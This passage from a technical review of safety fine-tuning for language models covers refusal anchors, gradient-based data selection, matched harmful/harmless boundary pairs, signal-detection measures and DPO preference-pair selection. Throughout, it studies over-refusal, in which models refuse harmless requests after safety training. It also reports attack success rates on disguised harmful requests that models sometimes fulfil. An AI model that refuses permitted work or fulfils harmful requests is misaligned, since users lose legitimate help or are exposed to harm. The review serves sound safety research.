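Yin and colleagues describe the results from 700 examples as comparable to those from the full dataset. That is generous, since the remaining attack success rates are two to six times as high, but the 700 examples still gave most of the benefit with under 2% of the data. They also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning slightly less than the full dataset did. However, the main comparison doesn't include a random set of 700, so we can't tell from it how much the selection rule contributed. A few hundred refusals of any kind might have restored most of the lost refusal behaviour.

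Some harmful requests are hard to classify as clear-cut or borderline. While the model reasons, its internal activity points strongly towards refusal, as it would for a clear-cut request, but the model then answers. Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in fine-tuned chat models. If the link between recognising harm and refusing has failed, it makes sense to train on requests that the model recognises as harmful but still answers.

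### Anchors the model writes itself

Companies seldom publish the data they used to teach a model to refuse, so a developer may have no original examples to replay. The method in *GR-SAP* gets substitutes from the model. For each of 38 topics, from self-harm to copyright, it has the model recall requests that it refused, and generates 512 candidates. Three filters then remove:

- the 5% of requests that a small language model finds most predictable and the 5% it finds least predictable, which tend to be trivial or garbled
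- near-duplicates
- requests that have little to do with their topic

Next, the model answers each remaining request, and a separate safety classifier checks the answers. If an answer is unsafe, the model writes a refusal after being told that the request is harmful, and that refusal becomes the target. Generating and filtering a set takes about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

The generation process favours clear-cut cases. Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the set, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of requests the model already handles. Removing the least predictable requests may also cut some unusual ones. To compensate, the method takes half of the anchors from requests the model first answered unsafely, if there are enough of them.

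*GR-SAP* tests whether this matters by leaving out the difficult requests. In both versions, anchors made up a tenth of the training data. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful, averaged over four safety benchmarks. The results after fine-tuning are also averaged over five tasks.

| | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.73 | 0.60 |
| No anchors | 6.28 | 0.95 |
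| Easy requests only | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Difficult requests included | 0.58 | 0.50 |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing easy and difficult requests at the same budget. On Llama 3, easy requests prevented only about half of the damage, while including difficult ones made the model much safer than it was originally. On OLMo 2, an open model that was already very safe, easy requests alone returned harmful responses to about their original level. Difficult requests therefore helped more on Llama 3, which had more room to improve.

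The two kinds of anchor differed in more than the request. The model wrote the refusals for difficult requests after being explicitly told to refuse, so these may have been blunter than its other responses. The study also didn't measure over-refusal, the problem one would expect blunt refusals of difficult requests to cause.

Generated anchors compared well with real ones. OLMo 2's original safety data are public, and replaying them gave 0.60% harmful responses, slightly more than the generated set. On Llama 3, Aegis gave 3.62% and BeaverTails 31.60%, so borrowing another dataset can be much worse than generating one. But too many anchors can weaken refusal. On Llama 3 with maths as the new task, raising anchors from 10% to 30% of the data increased harmful responses on the hardest benchmark from 0.9% to 8.1%.

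Selecting generated requests by gap score also worked better than selecting them at random. In DataRx's tests on a set made with this method, Llama 3's average attack success rate was 3.4% with gap-score selection and 12.0% with random selection.

### Task examples that wear refusal down

A developer can also reduce forgetting by changing the new data, as Sanyal et al. did by giving more weight to easy examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked which task examples damage safety the most.

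They started with Dolly, a harmless collection of 15,000 instructions and responses, and calculated the length of the loss gradient for each example on the original chat model. They then fine-tuned the model without anchors on 3,000 examples, choosing either those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, or a random sample. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

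| Task examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The difference persisted when the researchers trained models on four tasks in a row. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5's attack success rate was 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.1% with randomly selected examples and 10.2% with examples that had moderate gradients. Examples with the smallest gradients reduced the rate further, to 8.4%, but using them instead of moderate ones lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points across three models.

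Bach and colleagues looked for common features in 10,000 of the harmful examples. Responses averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 55 in the moderate group and 202 in the group with the smallest. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions about a supplied text. If a user asks whether a whale is a fish or a mammal, the target might be the single word "mammal", where a chat model would write a short paragraph. The model gives the bare word a low probability, so the loss and its gradient are large. Short responses also have fewer tokens to average over, which probably makes the gradient even larger. The researchers call this a format mismatch because the content is neither unusual nor unsafe.

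Bach and colleagues suggest that training on terse answers weakens refusals by pulling the model back towards its state before chat training, when it had learned neither the long, helpful style nor the refusals. The models trained on large-gradient examples ended up closer to the pretrained model's outputs and further from the chat model's. This is only a correlation, and larger updates would move a model further from its starting point in any case. But the size of the training steps isn't the whole problem, because limiting it helped much less than choosing different examples. It lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%.

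Results from *GR-SAP* suggest that the mismatch matters more than the shortness. Three of its tasks were multiple-choice questions whose prompts told the model to output only a letter. After training on these without anchors, Llama 3 gave between 4.8% and 6.9% harmful responses. After two maths tasks, where the model wrote out its reasoning, the figures were similar or higher, at 5.3% and 9.2%. A developer who needs terse answers can't filter them out, but adding "answer in one word" to the prompts may remove much of the mismatch. None of these experiments tested this directly.

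There are other warning signs besides large gradients. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with medical conversations, some of which contained dangerous advice. Their method uses a separate set of clinician-checked answers to learn a weight for each task example. After fine-tuning on the 80% of examples with the highest weights, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.3% of patients' questions safely, compared with 62.9% after fine-tuning on a random 80%. Choosing examples whose gradients resembled those of the checked answers gave 63.1%, barely better than random choice. The experiment used a single random seed and measured the safety of medical advice rather than refusal, so it provides little evidence about anchors. It does show that filtering by gradient cannot replace checking the quality of the answers.

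### An equal-budget test for borderline requests

None of these studies isolates borderline requests. The central rule ranks requests by how typical they are, not by margin. The other methods look for failures, which include requests the model nearly refused as well as requests it would fulfil every time. Sorting requests by a single response also depends heavily on chance. Larsen's repeated sampling suggests that some "easy" requests would have counted as "difficult" on another try.

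A proper test would sample the model's response to each request perhaps 20 times before fine-tuning, then sort the requests into three groups: those the model always refuses, those it refuses about half the time, and those it hardly ever refuses. Each anchor set would contain the same number of requests from the same topics, with refusals in the same style. People would check that every request is harmful. After fine-tuning, the researchers would measure retained and newly gained refusals separately, and repeat the runs often enough to distinguish differences between the sets from random variation.

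If the logistic regression example is a guide, requests the model refused about half the time should preserve the most old refusals after mild drift, and those it always refused should catch up after severe drift. Requests it hardly ever refused may well give the lowest attack success rate after either, but mostly through repair rather than by preserving old refusals. The test would also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to show whether the refusal boundary had moved too far.

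## Paired harmful and harmless requests near the refusal line

Anchors that are all harmful requests push a model towards refusing every request, which would give it an attack success rate of zero. In the sigmoid example, a single borderline anchor overshot until a harmless anchor cancelled its pull. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that replaying mostly refusals with hard labels increased over-refusal.

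In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 harmful requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios, 64 times each, and kept the 2,388 that it fulfilled sometimes but not always. They then trained the model on the half it fulfilled most often, using one of its own safe responses to each request as the target. The attack success rate on new disguised requests fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But the model also refused 83.8% of harmless requests written in the same style, up from 22.4%, and 32.0% of plain harmless requests, up from 4.5%. Training on the same number of ordinary requests raised these two refusal rates by only 10 and 0.2 percentage points, so the harmful examples caused most of the increase.

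### Why refusal spreads

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use "refusal trigger" to mean what is left of a harmful training example after the harmful part is removed. If the example is a request for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office, the trigger is a request for instructions on opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. A model that learns to refuse the first request may also refuse the second, because both mention the cabinet, the office and the documents.

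Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o extract these triggers and rewrite them so that they resembled the harmful originals less and less. They then took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that refuses very few requests and trained it to refuse the harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
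|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Paraphrase | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

When trained only on refusals, the model refused nearly everything. When training also included harmless examples, it refused less often as the wording moved further from the harmful original. In a separate test on Llama 2, the everyday questions that the model refused also produced internal activity closer to that produced by the triggers than the questions it answered did.

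Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that refusals spread because learning to refuse one request makes a model more likely to refuse others with similar gradients. This matches the formula for one anchor's effect on another input. In one example, they compare a question about eliminating jobs at a company with one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. The probabilities of refusing the two questions rose and fell together during safety training. The gradients of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes stayed similar from start to finish, so ordinary safety training did little to separate them.

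As a remedy, Lu and colleagues add a short stage before safety training. It uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes to train the model to represent the two groups differently in one of its middle layers. Their proof that this must make the gradients less similar has an inequality the wrong way round, but they also measured the similarity and found that it fell substantially. The table gives the percentage of harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench that each model answered, and the percentage of its responses to harmful requests that were safe.

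| Training | Llama 3 8B, lookalikes answered | Llama 3 8B, safe responses | Qwen2.5-7B, lookalikes answered | Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 59 | 93 | 34 | 95 |
| Lookalikes added to the training data | 59 | 91 | 53 | 95 |
| Extra stage first | 85 | 91 | 71 | 94 |

The extra stage greatly reduced over-refusal with almost no loss of safety, although Llama 3's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 56% to 51%. The middle row is more relevant to anchors, because adding 250 harmless lookalikes, with answers, to the training data made no difference to Llama 3 on this test. Those lookalikes came from XSTest, so they had no particular connection to the 1,000 harmful requests in the training data.

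Harmless examples seem to work better when they match the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples: 248 triggers taken from their own harmful examples, and about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. Llama 3 refused 21.1% of everyday questions after training with the triggers, compared with 57.2% after training with Alpaca. However, attacks succeeded more often with the triggers (8.0%) than with Alpaca (1.4%). The Alpaca result looks suspiciously bad, since that model also refused 96% of school maths problems, and Lu and colleagues did not have this problem with a similar mixture.

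A second comparison by Xue and colleagues doesn't depend on Alpaca. When they trained on rewritten triggers with one detail dropped, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and with several dropped, to 60.3%. Attack success fell to about 4% in both cases. Closely matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones therefore prevents many of these refusals but makes the model somewhat less safe.

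### How to build a boundary pair

A boundary pair makes this match explicit. A developer can build one in three steps:

1. Take a harmful request and keep its subject, style and approximate length.
2. Change the intent, so that the new request calls for an answer.
3. Get a response to each request, and check that the first is a refusal and the second is a real answer.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) pairs two requests about the Australian Border Force and the country's 2020 refugee policy. The first asks what role the agency played in carrying out the policy. The second asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. A general chat model could reasonably answer both. A model should refuse the second only if the service has a rule against political persuasion, so the developer needs to write the rule before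 labelling the pair.

If the harmful requests come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, every other difference between the datasets can get mixed up with harmfulness. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out this problem in research on models' internal activity, and it could also occur in training. For example, if the harmful requests are short and the harmless ones long, a model could learn to refuse short requests. The paper's method is to write a template and change only the phrase that determines whether the model should answer.

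The harmless request also shouldn't be obviously harmless. *The Safety Operator* (2026) advises against requests such as asking for security measures to prevent an attack, because models practically never refuse them. Its own harmless requests share sensitive words with the harmful ones but have an educational or fictional setting, and models refused about 18–20% of them. By this standard, the filing-cabinet trigger may be too obviously harmless, because it mentions retrieving documents legally.

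### A test on political persuasion

López-Ávila and colleagues tested boundary pairs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They wanted the model to refuse requests for propaganda, manipulation or targeted persuasion, but to keep answering factual questions about politics. Before training, it refused only 9.5% of the political requests it was supposed to refuse.

Training on refusals alone led to the usual problem of over-refusal. In the version with the most complete refusal data, the model refused 84.8% of the target requests after four passes through the data. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the safe requests in XSTest, up from 2%.

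A generator turned each harmful training request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The target mix was 40% clear cases, 40% borderline and 20% mixed. For the main test, López-Ávila and colleagues added only the 4,986 harmless counterparts to the training data, which already contained the original harmful requests. The model trained on refusals as hard labels for harmful requests and learned to match its original probabilities on harmless ones.

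They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs, built from an older collection of political requests.

| | Without the harmless counterparts | With the harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on the service. It would be good for a civics tutor, but might be unacceptable for requests about weapons.

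The effect is too large to be noise, because the refusal rate on harmless requests differed by at most 6.5 points between two random seeds at any stage of training. In a similar comparison on a second model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, refusals of harmless requests fell from 82.0% to 28.7% and refusals of harmful ones fell from 85.3% to 81.0%.

The benefit did not extend to XSTest, which covers many other subjects. In that comparison, over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2% for Qwen and rose slightly for DeepSeek, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Pairs about politics therefore can't be expected to correct over-refusal on locks or chemistry. A developer would need pairs for each subject, just as harmful anchors need a quota for each topic.

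López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets are not perfectly matched, so the comparisons don't isolate a cause. The main test has no control with the same number of unpaired harmless questions about politics. Such questions might have worked nearly as well, although the results from the rewritten triggers suggest that closeness helps. The same generator produced both the training and test pairs, so pairs written by people might be harder.

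### Hard cases that go missing

Qwen itself wrote the refusals in this experiment after being instructed to refuse, and a classifier checked each response. With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88% of the total) produced no acceptable refusal. Such requests are usually discarded. The model tends to answer them even when told not to, so they are probably among the hardest in the set. A developer who looked only at the finished dataset wouldn't know that a fifth of the requests were missing.

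Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 79 requests, or 0.20%. Another remedy was to attach a general refusal, taken from another request, to each failed request. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that any of these remedies produced the best final model, so the value of the recovered requests is still uncertain.

Filtering can also remove harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues kept a harmless request only if the model answered it at least once in four attempts, which removed about 9% of the harmless requests. The discarded requests are those the model over-refuses most consistently. A developer could keep them by writing the answers by hand or getting answers from another model.

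### Finding harmless requests near the boundary

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, select harmless requests by their position in a model's internal activity. Their method, RASS, works as follows:

1. A language model writes harmful requests in seven languages and 12 categories, then rewrites each as five harmless requests that look suspicious.
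2. Several chat models respond to the rewritten requests. For each language, the researchers set aside 120 that the models commonly refuse, as a reference set.
3. They record the target model's internal activity at the end of each request and compress it to a few dimensions. They then find the direction $v$ that leads from the average harmful request to the average request in the reference set.
4. They score the other harmless candidates, remove any that are still harmful, and keep the 100 with the highest scores in each category and language.

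The score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{(g(x) - g_{\text{harm}}) \cdot v}{\lVert g(x) - g_{\text{harm}} \rVert}$$

where $g(x)$ is the compressed activity for request $x$, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average for harmful requests and $v$ has length one. Scoring a request takes one forward pass, so it is much cheaper than generating a response and having another model judge it.

The selected requests from all the target models make up a test set of 8,400. The table compares refusal rates, in percent, on the English part of this set with those on the full pool of English candidates.

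| Model | Full pool | Selected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.7 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The method clearly finds requests that Llama 2 over-refuses, but Llama 2 also helped to choose the reference set. The other models still answered more than nine in ten of the selected requests. This may be because the score measures direction but not distance. A harmless request far from the boundary can score as high as one on the boundary if both lie in the same direction from the harmful requests. A developer who wants borderline requests should therefore still sample the model's responses to the selected ones.

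Training on the selected requests reduced refusals only slightly. Pan and colleagues trained two models on 2,400 of them, teaching each model to prefer an answer from GPT-4o to its own response. On a set of 1,000 hard lookalikes, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 76.5% to 73.8%, compared with 75.1% after training on randomly chosen candidates. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 52.3% to 49.5%, compared with 50.8% after training on random candidates. If the models refused only a minority of the training requests, as they did on the test set, most of the responses they learned to avoid were ordinary answers, which may explain the small gains. The study doesn't report whether the trained models still refused harmful requests, so even these gains could come from the models refusing less in general.

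López-Ávila and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and the experiments on refusal triggers and on the extra training stage all show that matched harmless examples can shape a boundary during safety training. None of this work included fine-tuning the finished models for an unrelated task. It remains untested whether the boundary survives later fine-tuning, and whether replaying the pairs would help.

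### Telling a sharper boundary from a shifted one

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them or because it has become readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

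$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily. Since $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, they add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total before calculating the shares.

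Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.68. If it later refuses 95% of harmful requests and 48.5% of harmless ones, its attack success rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, but $d'$ is still 1.68 because only the refusal boundary has moved. If it instead refuses 95% and 20%, $d'$ rises to 2.49, which means the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

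Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this to 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. All 13 refused more readily with prompts that stressed refusal (average $c$ of 0.30) than with prompts that stressed answering (0.55). The average $d'$ also differed between some types of prompt (2.46 for prompts that stressed answering, 2.25 for those that stressed evidence), but the direction of these differences varied from model to model, and the type of prompt explained much less of the variation in $d'$ than in $c$. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports a similar shift towards answering, in which its fixes for over-refusal made Llama models answer more safe requests but also more unsafe ones.

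The same calculation works for the training experiments. For Gupta and colleagues, the table counts any harmless response to a harmful request as a refusal, which is only an approximation.

| Experiment | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| López-Ávila, without harmless counterparts | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| López-Ávila, with harmless counterparts | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.89 | 0.29 |
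| Gupta, before training | 88.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 | −0.22 |
| Gupta, hardest harmful requests only | 97.9% | 83.8% | 1.05 | −1.51 |
| Gupta, hardest requests plus harmless lookalikes | 94.9% | 49.0% | 1.66 | −0.81 |
| Gupta, random requests plus harmless lookalikes | 92.1% | 30.0% | 1.94 | −0.44 |

The harmless counterparts made Qwen more likely to answer, but also considerably better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Training Llama on harmful requests alone made it worse at this, despite a much lower attack success rate. Adding an equal number of harmless lookalikes reversed much or nearly all of the decline, but didn't make Llama better at it than the original model.

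In the last two rows, the hardest requests gave a lower attack success rate than a random half of the pool, but more over-refusal and a lower $d'$. On a smaller Llama model, $d'$ was almost the same for both (1.41 and 1.43), and lower than before training (1.91). Choosing the hardest harmful requests as anchors therefore seems mainly to have moved the boundary towards refusal.

These formulas assume that the model's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. The value of $d'$ also depends on how difficult the test requests are, so it is only safe to compare models on the same set. And a response that asks a clarifying question or offers a safer alternative counts as a failure to refuse. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which disregards any increase in refusals of harmful requests if the model refuses more than 10% of harmless ones. This limits over-refusal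 but doesn't show whether the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses two paired test sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. Paired sets allow a more detailed check than separate rates for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones may handle both correctly in anywhere from 80% to 90% of the pairs. A developer testing boundary pairs as anchors could therefore count a pair as retained only if the model still handles both requests correctly after fine-tuning.

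## Preference pairs with large and small differences in quality

Many values are a matter of degree, with no clear line like the one between refusing and answering. Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is ready to show to a bank, and the plan has no cash-flow forecast. The best response points out the missing forecast at once. A response that mentions it after three paragraphs of praise is worse, and one that only praises the plan is worse still. Developers often teach such values with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In a clear-cut pair, the chosen response is much better than the rejected one, and in a borderline pair it is only slightly better.

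### How DPO learns from a pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by comparing it with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the training. It gives each response an implicit reward,

$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the model and the reference give to the response, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The implicit reward gap and the loss are

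$$\Delta = \hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l), \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

This is the logistic loss for a label of 1, with $\Delta$ in place of the score. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to $\Delta$ therefore has magnitude $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.95 at $\Delta = -3$, 0.5 at zero and 0.05 at 3.

However, $\Delta$ measures only how far the model's preference has moved from the reference model's. The two models are identical when training starts, so $\Delta$ is zero and every DPO pair's gradient has a weight of 0.5, whether or not the model already favours the chosen response. By contrast, a hard label on a request that the model already handles confidently produces almost no gradient.

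### Three results that disagree

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training on difficult pairs makes models worse. They randomly split UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs rated by language models, into two halves, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times, then trained new models on the easiest half of the pairs, those with the lowest average validation loss. They tested these models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-adjusted win rate was 27.1% for Mistral 7B and 24.9% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% after DPO on all the pairs.

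Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend almost the opposite. They computed $\Delta$ with a Llama 3 model that had already had preference training and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. They then used DPO to train a different model on these pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent.

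| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The gain over random pairs is only about one point, which is less than the standard error of a win rate in this range (about 1.3 points with 805 test prompts). Still, the small-gap pairs came out ahead on all four datasets, and they produced reward models that scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than those from random pairs.

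Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two responses' UltraFeedback ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap ranges, and DPO worked worse as the gap shrank. They then used DPO only for pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone for the other 7,387. This gave a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all pairs.

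This gain did not extend to Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language model as judge, where the method's win rate was 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO. The method also worked only when it used supervised training for few pairs. When it did so for all pairs with gaps below 1.5, about half the dataset, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the starting model's rate.

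### What each study counted as a small gap

The validation loss used by Gao and colleagues is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap. This loss falls steadily as $\Delta$ rises, so for any one scoring model, ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss is the same as ranking them from smallest to largest gap. Qi and colleagues keep the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues discard, so the formula for difficulty can't explain why their results differ.

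The different scoring models might explain why the two papers' results differ. Gao and colleagues scored each pair with models trained on other pairs from the same dataset, so a high loss means that the pair conflicts with the preferences in the rest of the dataset. Pairs with a high loss are therefore likely to be mislabelled or unusual. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so a small gap between the scores of two responses may only mean that the model hasn't learned to distinguish them.

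Qi and colleagues justify choosing small-gap pairs by showing that, among pairs with a positive gap, a smaller gap gives a larger gradient. That holds for the scoring model, but the model they then train starts with a gap of zero on every pair. They also rank by the signed gap, so pairs on which the scoring model disagrees with the label come first. On SHP, a reward model trained on the smallest-gap 5% scored 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the smallest-gap 10%. Bad labels among the hardest pairs could explain the lower score, but so could the smaller amount of data, which they didn't rule out by testing a random 5%.

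Wrong labels probably matter more than Gao and colleagues suggest. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and, when performance didn't recover, concluded that label noise isn't the main cause. But if a third of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would correct that third and make the other two thirds wrong. Of the three hardest pairs they print, they consider two mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen one talks enthusiastically about the football World Cup and never picks an option. Correcting labels with a reward model is a better test, and it raised the length-adjusted win rate by less than one point, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

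Unlike the implicit gap, the rating gap used by Pang and colleagues measures how much better a judge considers the chosen response, regardless of what the model being trained has learned. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between implicit gaps and the gaps given by a separate reward model, although implicit gaps from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed strongly with each other. A pair can therefore be clear-cut for a judge but borderline for the model.

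Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that such pairs are the most useful. If $r$ is the score from a reward model, they rank pairs by

$$M = |r(y_w) - r(y_l)| - |\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)|$$

A high value means that the gap between the two answers is large for the reward model and very small for the language model. Using absolute values limits the effect of the reward model's mistakes. In one pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model's gap was 5.5 in favour of the right one. Without the absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, about seven times the average, and training would favour the wrong answer. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. When Huang and colleagues trained two chat models on the top 40% of pairs by each measure, the combined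 measure gave better results than either gap alone.

This explains much of the conflict. A small gap in the judge's ratings makes the label doubtful, but if the label is right, a small gap in the model's implicit rewards means the model still has something to learn. The best pairs for teaching a preference are therefore those that people find clear-cut but the model still scores about equally.

Pairs with a very large rating gap mainly teach a model to avoid terrible responses, which it may rarely produce anyway. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, while that of the rejected ones fell from 3.70 to 0.92. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first uses pairs with large gaps to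 teach the model which strategy suits a problem, then pairs with small gaps to teach it to carry out that strategy well.

### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response drops from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected one from −11 to −16. The difference grows from 1 to 4, which lowers the loss, but the chosen response is now about seven times less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both responses fell on test data.

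The gradient shows when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen response, and the second from lowering the probability of the rejected one. If the two responses share most of their features and $g_l$ is the longer gradient, the second term can outweigh the first.

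Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained Llama 3 8B on a single prompt to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the chosen response.

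Their similarity score has the same form as the bracket above with its sign reversed, but it uses the sums of the model's internal representations of the two responses instead of the gradients. Interactions between pairs may add to the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step also raises the probability of paraphrases of the chosen response. If a paraphrase is the rejected response in another pair, the two pairs work against each other.

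Pang and colleagues use this loss of probability to explain why their small-gap pairs do better with supervised training, which only raises the probability of the chosen response. Their own data give this explanation limited support. Pairs with small rating gaps tended to have responses that were further apart in an embedding space, although they suspect the embedding model may be at fault. Removing the tenth of pairs that scored highest on Razin and colleagues' similarity measure didn't help either, with a win rate of 8.1% against 9.4% for plain DPO. Two responses can be equally good without being alike, so a developer has to check quality and similarity separately.

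### Quality gaps and value gaps

A large gap in quality may be unrelated to the value a developer wants to teach. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced when models acquire their positions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. They asked the models 550 questions on these topics at many points during training. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each response was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

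Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was neutral on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of support by 0.15 and left neutrality almost unchanged. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

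Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the pairs, whose chosen and rejected responses usually expressed similar values and differed in length, tone or style. However, one variant of DPO raised support on climate change by 0.27.

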